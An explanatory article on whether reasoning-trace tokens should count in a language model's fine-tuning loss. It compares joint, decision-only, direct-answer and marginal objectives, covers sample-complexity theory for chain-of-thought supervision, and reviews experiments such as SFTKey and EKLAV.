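# Should reasoning tokens count in a language model's training likelihood?

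## What does it mean to count reasoning tokens in the likelihood?

Many current language models write out some working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer a question. The trace can run to thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and a short answer, choice or action follows it. The tokens of the trace are *reasoning tokens*, and those of the answer are *decision tokens*. Users mostly care about the decision, but the model produces both parts by the same mechanism, and ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them. Developers show the model complete examples and adjust it to make both the trace and the decision more probable.

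Some researchers doubt that reasoning tokens belong in the likelihood. They may score only the decision, either keeping the reasoning in the context or removing it from the data. They may also treat the reasoning as unobserved and score the decision by its probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have produced. These objectives are mathematically different and require different data, but papers often give them the same name.

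### Likelihoods, masks and rewards

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text, called its *likelihood* under the model, is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each successive token. This product is tiny for long texts, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and reverse the sign so that smaller is better. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to this negative log-likelihood, a token given 0.5 adds 0.693, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.605.

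Next-token training lowers that sum by gradient descent, which computes how the sum would change with each of the model's internal weights, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Pretraining does this on a huge general corpus, and *supervised fine-tuning* does it on a smaller set of examples, each a prompt with a response worth imitating. At every position the model receives the reference text up to that point, even if it would have written something different. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

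A *loss mask* marks each token as counted or ignored in the likelihood sum. People usually use it to leave out the prompt, since the model doesn't need to predict the user's question. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source training tool, a label of −100 removes a token from the loss, and for data split into prompts and completions, the tool ignores the prompt by default. The documentation's worked example, from a medical reasoning dataset, puts both the reasoning trace and the answer in the completion, so the loss includes every reasoning token unless the user deliberately changes the setup.

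In *policy-gradient reinforcement learning*, the model samples its own responses instead of training on a reference response. A grader scores them, and the update makes the sampled tokens more or less probable according to the score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the update as the direction in weight space that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. Algorithms without a separate network for valuing individual tokens give every token in a response the same number. The reasoning tokens are therefore included in the update even if the grader looks only at the final answer.

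### Four objectives for one question

Let x be the question, z the trace and y the correct decision. p(z | x) is the probability that the model generates this trace given the question, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that it gives the correct decision given both the question and the trace. Each is a product of next-token probabilities.

The *joint loss* scores the trace and the decision together:

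joint loss = −log p(z, y | x) = −log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

The right-hand side follows from the chain rule of probability, and *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses the same split to describe training on worked solutions. The first term measures how well the model imitates the trace, and the second measures how well it produces the answer given that trace.

Removing the first term gives the *decision-only loss*:

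decision-only loss = −log p(y | x, z)

The trace stays in the input, but the mask excludes its tokens from the sum. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, train first on the joint loss and then on this masked loss. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two losses for models that use software tools, where the decision tokens include the tool calls as well as the final answer.

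A decision-only loss still requires a reasoning trace, and the source of that trace affects what the model can learn from the loss. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, take traces from a larger teacher model. They point out that a teacher's trace typically ends by stating the answer, so the student can read the decision from the context without reasoning towards it. p(y | x, z) is then close to 1 from the start, and the loss has little left to correct. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must decide whether to intervene or abstain. It uses traces the model itself wrote before any fine-tuning, and keeps only those that led to the correct decision. It excludes rationales written with the answer already known, because these are by construction after-the-fact explanations.

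The *direct-answer loss* has no trace at all:

direct-answer loss = −log p(y | x, no trace)

In *MathShikkha*, Ali and Hossain (2026) compared the joint loss with answer-only training by fine-tuning small models on Bangla mathematics problems. One version's target was the trace followed by the answer, and the other's was the answer alone. Both versions used the same code to mask only the prompt, so they differed only in their data. The decision-only loss instead keeps the data the same and changes the mask.

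The direct-answer loss can teach a model that already reasons to skip its reasoning. Some chat templates, the formatting rules that wrap a conversation, insert an empty reasoning block when a response lacks one. Unless the mask covers that block, the loss trains the model to open its reasoning and close it immediately. Singh and colleagues mask the block for this reason. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) describes the more general risk that a model can lower its loss on responses without reasoning by learning to omit reasoning.

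Last comes the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the decision over every route to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all traces z

marginal loss = −log p(y | x)

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as the target for fine-tuning. It treats a reasoning model as a latent-variable model, meaning a statistical model with an unobserved part, which here is the trace. As with the direct-answer loss, the training data needs only questions and answers, but the model reasons before it answers. The sum runs over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) calls the objective intractable for that reason, and practical methods estimate it from sampled traces.

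Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong answers is close to this last objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, reinforcement learning maximises the average of p(y | x), while maximum likelihood maximises the average of log p(y | x).

### Why "answer-only" is ambiguous

Papers use "answer-only" for three of the four objectives. Ali and Hossain use it for the direct-answer loss. The full title of *EKLAV* uses "answer only supervision" for a decision-only loss with the teacher's trace in the context, but the paper also calls its trace-free baseline answer-only. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, uses the term for question–answer pairs on which to pursue the marginal likelihood.

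| Objective | What precedes the decision in training | What the loss scores | "Answer-only" in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss | Question and one written trace | Trace and decision | – |
| Decision-only loss | Question and one written trace | Decision | Singh and colleagues (main method) |
| Direct-answer loss | Question alone | Decision | Ali and Hossain; Singh and colleagues (baseline) |
| Marginal likelihood | Question and any trace the model might write | Decision, averaged over traces | Korman |

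A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. For instance, even if direct-answer training damages a model, masking a trace might not, because the model can still use the masked trace.

"We masked the reasoning" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the model could see the reasoning or which tokens remained in the loss. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), two copies of one model act as teacher and student, and the masked part of the trace is removed from the student's context as well as its loss. At the extreme setting, the student sees only the question and must output only the solution, which makes the method closer to direct-answer training. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early experiment to shorten overlong reasoning, which masked both the reasoning and the answer and trained only on the closing marker of the trace.

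### A case with two traces

Suppose a model can write only two traces for some question. It writes trace 1 with probability 0.7 and then gives the right answer with probability 0.9. It writes trace 2 with probability 0.3 and then gives the right answer with probability 0.2.

If the training example contains trace 1 and the right answer, the joint probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the joint loss is 0.462. The trace contributes 0.357 of that loss and the answer contributes 0.105. The decision-only loss is just the answer's 0.105. The marginal likelihood adds the probabilities of reaching the right answer through either trace, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and a loss of 0.371.

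The direct-answer loss depends on the probability that the model answers correctly without reasoning first, which can't be derived from these figures. If that probability were 0.4, the loss would be 0.916. "The probability of the answer given the question" can mean either this 0.4 or the 0.69, depending on whether the model reasons first.

The sizes of these losses are not comparable because they measure the probabilities of different events. The model gets this question wrong 31% of the time despite a decision-only loss of just 0.105, because that loss is conditional on trace 1, which the model does not always write. Averaging the decision-only loss over the model's own traces does not give the marginal loss. That average is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 1.609, or 0.557, well above the marginal loss of 0.371. It is higher because taking the logarithm for each trace separately gives the bad trace a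 large loss, whereas the marginal likelihood averages the probabilities first, so a good trace can make up for a bad one.

If training drove the joint loss to zero, the model would always write trace 1 and always follow it with the right answer. If training drove the decision-only loss to zero, the chance of a right answer after trace 1 would rise from 0.9 to 1. If nothing else changed, the model would still write trace 2 three times in ten, and its overall chance of being right would be 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76. The marginal loss reaches zero whenever the model is always right, whatever mix of traces it writes.

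If the training example instead contains trace 2, again with the right answer, the joint loss is 2.813, of which 1.204 comes from the trace. Lowering that part makes trace 2 more common, although it leads to the right answer only one time in five. Scoring the trace helps when the trace is worth repeating. The decision-only loss, 1.609, would instead train the model to reach the right answer from a poor trace, which might mean learning to ignore its contents.

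### What a mask removes and what it leaves

The figure of 0.76 depends on the assumption that decision-only training does not change which traces the model produces. This assumption holds for the formula but only partly for a real network.

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, computes a vector called the *hidden state* at every token position and refines it through a stack of layers. Through attention, later positions draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. A mask removes the loss term for predicting a reasoning token but leaves the token's hidden state, which affects the probabilities of the decision tokens. When training traces the decision loss back through the network, it therefore passes through the masked positions. Singh and colleagues state that the derivative of the answer loss with respect to a masked token's representation can be nonzero. The dependence is especially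 clear for the first decision token, which the model predicts from the hidden state at the position just before it, a position the mask usually covers.

Shi and colleagues describe the reasoning tokens in their second stage as "excluded from gradient computation". This is accurate in that the tokens have no direct loss, but it could mislead readers because gradients still pass through them.

However, the gradient along this path is limited because the reference trace is fixed text. It can change how the model processes that text and what it extracts from it, but it carries no information about whether another trace would have worked better. In the two-trace case, it provides a signal to raise the 0.9 but none to raise or lower the 0.7.

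The 0.7 can still change. The same weights compute both p(z | x) and p(y | x, z), so an update that improves the decision also changes the probabilities of the tokens before it. No term in the loss controls the direction of that change.

Some evidence of such drift comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained models to rank passages and tables by relevance to a query. After training with their method, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote passage-ranking traces averaging 198 words, against 312 after training on the joint loss. Drift may not explain the whole difference, because the joint loss also teaches the model to copy a wordy teacher, and their method moves part of the trace into the prompt as well as masking the rest. The table task gives better evidence because it includes the model before fine-tuning. They measured how well a trace's mentions of the candidate tables predicted which table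 the model then ranked first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell from 0.373 before fine-tuning to 0.264 afterwards, although no reasoning token had carried any loss. Changes in the rankings themselves could explain some of the fall, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Drift of this kind matters because a deployed model's decision depends on the trace it writes. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. Whatever the person needs later has to be on the board. Similarly, the tokens written so far are the only thing that carries information from one step of generation to the next (models do store some intermediate results, but only ones they could recompute from the tokens). During decision-only training the model is always given a trace,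 but once deployed it has to decide from whatever it wrote itself.

Counting tokens also requires deciding where the trace ends. Shi and colleagues begin counting immediately after the marker that closes the reasoning, so nothing in their second stage directly trains the model to stop reasoning and answer. A mask that begins one token earlier would include that marker. Singh and colleagues could not locate the closing marker reliably by tokenizing it in isolation, because its division into tokens can depend on the neighbouring characters, so they searched the decoded text for it instead.

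### The imbalance in length

Reasoning traces are much longer than decisions, so decisions contribute little to a joint loss averaged over all tokens. In a response with 995 reasoning tokens and 5 decision tokens, the decision supplies 5 of the 1,000 terms, or 0.5%. Shi and colleagues' main complaint about ordinary fine-tuning is that the part of the response that determines whether it is correct makes up very little of the training loss. The proportion varies widely between tasks. For the three stronger models that Ali and Hossain tested, outputs with a trace were 15 to 52 times as long as outputs without one, which would put the answer at roughly 2 to 7% of the text.

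Reasoning tokens' share of the training signal can differ from their share of the terms in the likelihood. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that the gradient on the correct token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) is the predicted probability minus 1. A token the model already predicts at 0.99 therefore has a gradient of size 0.01, while one predicted at 0.5 has a gradient of size 0.5. Long traces contain many easy tokens, such as the digits of a simple sum. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that losses within long traces have a severe long tail, with a minority of hard tokens supplying most of the signal.

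An invented example shows the size of the correction. In it, 895 of the reasoning tokens have probability 0.99, the other 100 have probability 0.3, and the 5 decision tokens have probability 0.5. The total loss is about 132.9, and the decision accounts for 3.5 of it, or 2.6%. This is about five times the decision's 0.5% share of the terms, but still a very small part of the loss.

The effect of masking the trace depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over tokens. Shi and colleagues write both of their losses as sums, so masking the trace leaves the weight of each decision token unchanged. Singh and colleagues divide by the number of unmasked tokens, so masking raises that weight. In the example above, it would rise from 1/1,000 under the joint loss to 1/5 under the decision-only loss, a 200-fold increase. Common optimisers rescale gradients and so offset part of this increase,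 but an experiment that switches from one loss to the other at the same learning rate may still change the effective step size as well as the objective.

The disproportion can also have effects beyond the loss on the decision. Korman trained a second model to write a trace when given both the question and the answer. When trained with plain negative log-likelihood, this model tended to ignore the answer it was given, and some of its traces led to a wrong answer. Korman thinks the likely reason is that traces are so much longer than answers, and added a loss term that compares traces leading to correct and incorrect answers.

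Whether the imbalance is a defect depends on whether the difficulty of the task is in the reasoning or in the decision. In arithmetic, if the trace is correct up to its last line, the decision tokens do almost nothing but copy the result, so a small share of the loss may be enough for them. Work on critical tokens supports this view. It finds that replacing certain single words in a solution turns a correct answer into a wrong one, while most words have harmless substitutes. On such tasks, much of what determines the answer is in the 995 reasoning tokens that a decision-only loss would mask. In other tasks, such as judging whether to intervene, the trace may leave the decision open. The model then has more to learn from the last few tokens, but they get only 0.5% of the weight in an averaged loss. Some methods therefore keep both parts in the loss and weight the reasoning separately.

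## How many fewer examples are needed when the reasoning is supervised?

If a task is difficult because of its reasoning, a learner that sees the reasoning should need fewer examples than one that sees only the answers. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a simplified model of text generation that makes it possible to calculate how many fewer.

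In their model, an unknown rule called a *next-token generator* takes a string of tokens and outputs one more. Starting from a prompt, the rule runs T times, appending each new token to the string before the next run. It stays the same at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. The T new tokens form the trace, and the last one is the answer. The training algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. For each training prompt, it gets all T tokens under *chain-of-thought supervision* and only the last under *end-to-end supervision*. In both cases, the test is to predict the final token for a new prompt.

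The *sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples that guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new prompts. The guarantee must hold for every distribution of prompts and for every choice of the true rule among the candidates.

This number depends on how flexible the candidates are. For rules that answer yes or no, the standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least c" can give either answer for a single number, but no choice of c gives yes for 3 and no for 5, so their VC dimension is 1. Ordinary learning with a set of rules of VC dimension d requires a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

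### How the number grows with the length of the trace

Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d · T when training uses only final tokens, and at most in proportion to d · log T when it uses traces. Both bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of strings on which the rule's behaviour matters. A set of m traces contains every string the rule was applied to, m · T in total, so the logarithm grows with log T. With only final tokens, each prompt could have continued in up to 2^T ways, so the logarithm grows with T. For some sets of candidate rules, growth in proportion to T is unavoidable without traces.

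*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining log T. For any set of candidates with a finite VC dimension, the number of traces needed does not depend on T.

Their proof turns each trace into T ordinary examples, where the i-th example has the prompt plus the first i − 1 tokens as its input and the i-th token as its label. They run a known compression procedure on this enlarged dataset, which builds a predictor as the majority vote of a few simpler ones, and adapt it so that each of these depends on only a few whole traces. A small part of the original data is then enough to rebuild the predictor, even though it fits all of the data. It can't have memorised the traces it was not built from, so its success on them is evidence that it will also succeed on new prompts. The number of traces needed to rebuild it depends on the candidates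 and not on T, although it can be exponential in the VC dimension.

Hanneke and colleagues found that when training uses only final tokens, the number of examples needed can grow with the number of reasoning steps at almost any rate between constant and linear. In their construction, each candidate rule has its own infinite string of bits. If the prompt matches the beginning of that string, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. This set of rules has VC dimension 1. Suppose the hidden string begins with T zeros, and the T prompts are one zero, two zeros, and so on up to T zeros. After T steps, the prompt with k zeros yields the bit at position k + T. The final tokens are therefore T different bits, and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. A single trace from the longest prompt contains all T bits.

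The VC dimension grows more slowly when ones may appear only at certain positions in the hidden string. If those positions are the perfect squares, or a shifted copy of that pattern, the VC dimension after T steps is about √T, because no stretch of T positions contains more than √T of them. If only one position is permitted, the VC dimension stays constant, and supervising the traces can save very few examples. The length of the reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine how many examples supervising it will save.

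Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, showed that the best learner needs no more examples, up to a constant factor, to reproduce entire traces than to predict one next token. Li also showed that picking at random among the candidates that fit every training trace can require about d · log T / ε examples. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removed the logarithm with a simple method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token. Ordinary training produces only one model, so the logarithm may well remain in practice, though its effect is mild, since log₂ T is only about 10 for a trace of 1,000 tokens.

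Traces can also save computation. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold, where the weights are hidden. A learner given traces can find matching weights in polynomial time by linear programming. No polynomial-time learner exists when only the answers are given, assuming that certain simple circuits are as hard to learn as cryptographers believe. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this saving in computation may be the biggest advantage of training on traces.

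### How much a trace narrows the candidates

These bounds cover the worst case over all prompts and rules. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, instead measure the value of a trace in a particular problem. For the true rule and one rival, they take the probability that both produce the same trace and the same answer on a random prompt. The less often the two match, the faster examples will expose the rival:

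information against one rival = −log P(same trace and same answer)

The *CoT information*, I, is the smallest such value among all rivals that give wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of prompts. Each of these rivals survives one example with probability at most e^(−I), and m examples with probability at most e^(−mI). Adding this up over all the candidates gives a sufficient number of examples:

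m = (log(number of candidates) + log(1/δ)) / I

Without traces, the usual bound has ε in place of I, so one traced example is worth I/ε answer-only examples. If the trace is unrelated to the answer, I is roughly ε and the trace adds nothing. I is infinite when every trace contains the whole rule, and one example is then enough.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on two toy problems, and the predicted benefit of traces differed a hundredfold between them. The first was a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads a string, and its trace was the list of states. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that traces would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and simulations gave a factor between 100 and 1,000. The second was a threshold rule over the last 8 bits, run for 16 steps. The measure predicted a factor of 6, and simulations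 gave about 5.

### Twenty bits and a secret subset

Suppose each prompt is a string of 20 random bits, and the answer depends on a fixed, secret subset of the 20 positions. The answer is the parity of the bits in that subset, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible subsets.

Each final parity gives the learner one linear equation in 20 unknowns, which are whether each position belongs to the subset. Solving for them takes at least 20 equations, and 20 random equations are enough only 29% of the time, because some often follow from the others.

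Now let the trace list the running parity after each position. A four-bit case shows what it reveals. If the prompt is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 0, then:

- Position 1 is in the subset, because its bit is 1 and the parity changed from its starting value of 0.
- Position 2 remains unknown, because its bit is 0 and could not have changed the parity.
- Position 3 is in the subset, because its bit is 1 and the parity changed.
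- Position 4 is not, because its bit is 1 and the parity stayed the same.

The final parity alone would have told the learner only that an even number of positions 1, 3 and 4 are in the subset.

A trace therefore settles every position where the prompt has a one, on average half of them. After m examples, a given position is still unknown with probability 2^(−m), so the probability that all 20 are known is (1 − 2^(−m))^20.

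| Examples | Chance that traces have fixed the subset | Fewest subsets that fit the final parities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 65,536 |
| 8 | 92% | 4,096 |
| 12 | 99.5% | 256 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 1 |

Eight traced examples are usually enough. The gap between traced examples and examples that give only the final parity widens as the strings get longer, because the number of traces needed grows only with the logarithm of the length. With 1,000 positions, 14 traces are enough 94% of the time, while learning from final parities alone requires at least 1,000 examples.

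The reduction in examples depends on the prompts as well as the rule. If every prompt contained exactly one 1, the final parity would show whether the position of that 1 was in the subset, so the trace would add no information.

CoT information does not capture the saving in this example. Two subsets that differ in one position produce the same trace when that position's bit is 0, which happens half the time, and they produce the same final parity equally often. I is therefore log 2 with or without traces, and in both cases the formula gives about 24 examples for a 92% chance of success. The formula treats every rival as if it were as hard to rule out as the closest one, but only 20 rivals differ from the true subset in a single position. A typical rival differs in ten, and produces the same trace as the true subset on only one prompt in 1,024. The measure gives a valid guarantee, but a small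 value of I does not prove that traces are useless.

A trained network may not use its examples as efficiently as this calculation assumes. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports experiments with transformers on 100-bit parities. When every trace went through the positions in the same order, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on the size of the secret subset. When each trace used an order chosen at random from several, traces still helped, but the number of examples needed grew almost in proportion to the subset's size.

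### What carries over to language models

The theory varies which tokens the learner sees, whereas the joint and decision-only losses differ in which visible tokens they score. A learner that fits every token of every trace drives the joint loss to zero. A learner that searches for a rule whose own T-step output ends in the right answer is maximising the marginal likelihood, in the special case where each prompt has only one possible trace. The decision-only loss corresponds to neither kind of supervision.

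The parity problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose the answer is the twentieth running parity, and the model sees the first nineteen in its context. To predict the answer, it only has to learn whether position 20 is in the subset. It can reach zero decision-only loss without learning anything about the other 19 positions, and then fail when it has to write its own trace. In terms of the proof by Hanneke and colleagues, the mask keeps only one of the T examples in each trace. A pretrained model may already be able to carry out the earlier steps, so only experiments can show how much masking hurts performance in practice.

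The theory also doesn't determine how heavily to weight the reasoning. If some candidate fits every token perfectly, its loss is zero under any positive weights, so changing the weights doesn't change which candidates are best. The weights start to matter when no candidate can fit every token, but the theorems assume that one always can.

For transformers, the number of examples needed can still grow logarithmically with context length, because a longer context makes the transformer itself more flexible. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, analysed a simplified version in which attention selects only the highest-scoring positions. They found that fitting every step of the traces takes a number of examples proportional to depth × parameters × log(context length × parameters), and that no other method of learning from traces can do much better in the worst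 case. This result favours the joint loss. But for a model with 30 layers and a billion parameters, the product is 30 billion before the logarithm, and fine-tuning works in practice with far fewer examples, presumably because pretraining has already ruled out most of the candidates.

Real models also sample their tokens. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) replaced the fixed rule with one that assigns probabilities, and measured error by the extra log loss on the final token. A trace then shows one random draw at each step, like a single toss of a coin whose bias the learner wants to know. For some sets of candidates, the number of traces needed grows in proportion to their length, so the result of Hanneke and colleagues does not hold in general. Traces can still greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For logistic rules that read the last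 d tokens and run for d² steps, Doron-Arad and colleagues found that about d/ε traces are enough to reach error ε, compared with about d²/ε final answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the rule reads the last 100 tokens, learning from traces therefore takes roughly a hundredth as many examples.

The choice of loss depends most on the assumption that the true rule wrote the traces and is among the candidates. This assumption can fail because people and teacher models write traces that skip steps, contain mistakes or use methods the student cannot reproduce. In the CoT information paper, Altabaa and colleagues describe a case where some candidate gets every answer right but no candidate ever reproduces a trace. A learner that counts an example as correct only if both trace and answer match then scores every candidate as equally bad, so it cannot identify the one with the right answers.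 Dropping the traces would restore the ordinary guarantee. They suggest that future methods could balance errors in the trace against errors in the answer, so that trying to fit traces the learner cannot reproduce does not make its answers worse.

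## What happens when fine-tuning masks the loss on a written trace?

Masking the trace, so that only the decision counts towards the loss, is the simplest way to stop a model from fitting reasoning it cannot reproduce. A joint loss, which counts both the trace and the decision, is still common. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a reasoning model whose fine-tuning loss covers the last response in a conversation and its trace. Experiments comparing the two losses have had conflicting results. In one, masking the trace made student models far less accurate, but in another it raised the share of tasks an agent completed from 17.5% to 86%.

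### Students fresh from pretraining

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) tested the mask on four open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that had been pretrained but not trained further. Each training sequence held a question, a long trace from a stronger reasoning model, and an answer. The model being trained, the student, always received the whole sequence as input, but they varied which parts counted towards the loss. Half of that loss was the usual negative log-likelihood, and the other half pulled the student's token probabilities towards those of a larger Qwen3 model.

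They measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy was lowest when the loss covered only the answer, and adding the question helped little. Every version that included the trace in the loss did much better, with only small differences between them. Even masking the answer, so that the loss covered only the trace, lowered accuracy very little.

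The likely reason is that the traces already contained the answers. In samples of 100 examples from each of two datasets, the final answer matched the one in the trace in 100 and 99 cases, respectively. A student trained to write the trace therefore also learns to produce the answer, while one trained only on the answer can copy it from the trace in its context. A shortage of decision tokens doesn't explain the result, because the answer sections restated the solution at some length and made up 18.8% of the average sequence in the largest dataset.

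Chen and colleagues also found that training on the first half of each sequence kept about 91% of the performance of full-sequence training, even though that half would usually end partway through the trace. Training on the last half worked considerably less well. These students mostly needed to learn how to start and sustain a long piece of reasoning, which a decision-only loss never trains directly.

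### Accuracy and format in SFTKey

Shi and colleagues got better accuracy from the decision-only loss, but often at the cost of the output's structure. They compared four training strategies:

- the joint loss on ordinary data
- the joint loss on data with tags around the trace and the answer
- the decision-only loss on the tagged data
- the joint loss followed by the decision-only loss, both on the tagged data, which they named SFTKey

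They used five models and four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenR1-Math-220k (a broader range of mathematics), OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science) and CoT-Collection (mixed reasoning tasks). A larger language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The format score was the share of outputs with every tag in place, and the combined score was 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format. The averages over the four datasets were:

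| Model | Measure | Joint, no tags | Joint, tags | Decision-only | SFTKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Score | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.722 | 0.844 |
| | Accuracy | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.779 |
| | Format | 0.907 | 0.972 | 0.751 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Score | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.502 | 0.805 |
| | Accuracy | 0.672 | 0.670 | 0.718 | 0.737 |
| | Format | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0 | 0.963 |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base | Score | 0.686 | 0.676 | 0.460 | 0.701 |
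| | Accuracy | 0.576 | 0.556 | 0.628 | 0.611 |
| | Format | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.068 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Score | 0.418 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| | Accuracy | 0.597 | 0.572 | 0.627 | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Score | 0.347 | 0.380 | 0.389 | 0.388 |
| | Accuracy | 0.496 | 0.544 | 0.556 | 0.554 |

The joint loss with tags and the decision-only loss differ only in the mask. The decision-only loss gave higher accuracy on four of the five models, by 1.2 to 7.1 points, and lower accuracy on Qwen3-8B-Base, by 2.0 points.

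Its format scores were much worse. Qwen2.5-7B never produced the full set of tags, which is unsurprising because the mask covered the tags around the trace. A format score of zero means only that a program could not find reasoning between the tags, so the model may still have written some. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the two accuracies are almost equal, so format accounts for the whole gap between the decision-only score of 0.722 and the 0.767 from ordinary fine-tuning. The two smallest models have no format row because all their format scores must have been zero, as shown by combined scores that equal 0.7 times their accuracy under every strategy.

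SFTKey had the highest combined score on the three stronger models. For Qwen3-8B-Base, nearly all of its accuracy gain over the joint loss with tags came from OpenR1-Math-220k, where accuracy rose from 0.613 to 0.812. Accuracy on the other three datasets changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar gain on OpenR1-Math-220k, from 0.438 to 0.653. SFTKey also trains for longer, and Shi and colleagues did not give the joint loss the same extra training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the mask.

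Several published averages don't match the scores in their rows, so the averages above are calculated from the individual dataset scores where the two disagree. The largest error is in the decision-only average for Qwen2.5-1.5B, published as 0.4517. The four scores in that row average 0.389, which makes the decision-only loss almost equal to SFTKey instead of well ahead of it. In the separate accuracy results, the decision-only average given for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.7512, is its format average. Three of the four accuracy rows for Qwen2.5-1.5B also have identical values for GSM8K and CoT-Collection, possibly because of a copying mistake.

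Four of the five published gains over ordinary fine-tuning are relative increases, such as 10.05% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The fifth, 4.12% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, is a difference in points, equivalent to a relative increase of 11.9%. In points, the five gains in combined score are 7.7, 4.6, 1.4, 1.0 and 4.1, with a mean of 3.8. The mean gain in accuracy is 4.9 points.

### Moving part of the trace into the prompt

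Singh and colleagues started with models that could already reason. In their main task, the model reads a query and a passage, reasons about whether the passage is relevant, and then answers "true" or "false". The probability it gives to "true" determines the passage's rank.

The EKLAV method splits the teacher's trace in two. The first half of the sentences goes into the prompt as a hint, after a filter removes any that give a verdict. The second half stays in the response but is masked, so only the final true or false counts towards the loss. At test time, the model gets no teacher text and has to write its own trace.

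Singh and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the first ten results. On a 0-to-100 scale, EKLAV scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher than the joint loss on each of four models, and it did better in 41 of 48 comparisons across models and subject areas.

The mask alone did not produce this gain. Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a plain decision-only loss, leaving the entire trace in the response. This version averaged 30.3, compared with 31.5 for the joint loss and 34.2 for EKLAV, and it scored below the joint loss in ten of the twelve subject areas. The hint therefore matters more than the mask, although this ablation doesn't separate the effect of moving text into the prompt from the effect of removing the verdicts. The plain mask also did worse than the joint loss in Chen and colleagues' experiments, by a much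 wider margin.

Singh and colleagues caution that a low training loss is weak evidence of what the model has learned, because the second half of the trace can still reveal the verdict. When the second pass through the data began, EKLAV's training loss fell about tenfold while its loss on held-out examples hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the model was memorising answers to its training examples.

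The training objective also affected how the models reasoned. After joint training, Qwen3-8B typically gave its first verdict 37% of the way through the trace, and it reversed a verdict in 16% of traces. After EKLAV, it typically gave its first verdict 85% of the way through and reversed a verdict in only 5% of traces. The teacher often judged early and elaborated afterwards, and the student probably learned to do the same from the joint loss.

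In a second task, Qwen3-8B ranked tables by their relevance to a question. Here, EKLAV put the teacher's whole trace in the prompt, including the final ranking. Singh and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks similar to the training data and four less familiar ones, with these average scores:

| Benchmarks | Before fine-tuning | Direct-answer loss | Joint loss | EKLAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
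| Similar to training data | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Less familiar | 84.2 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

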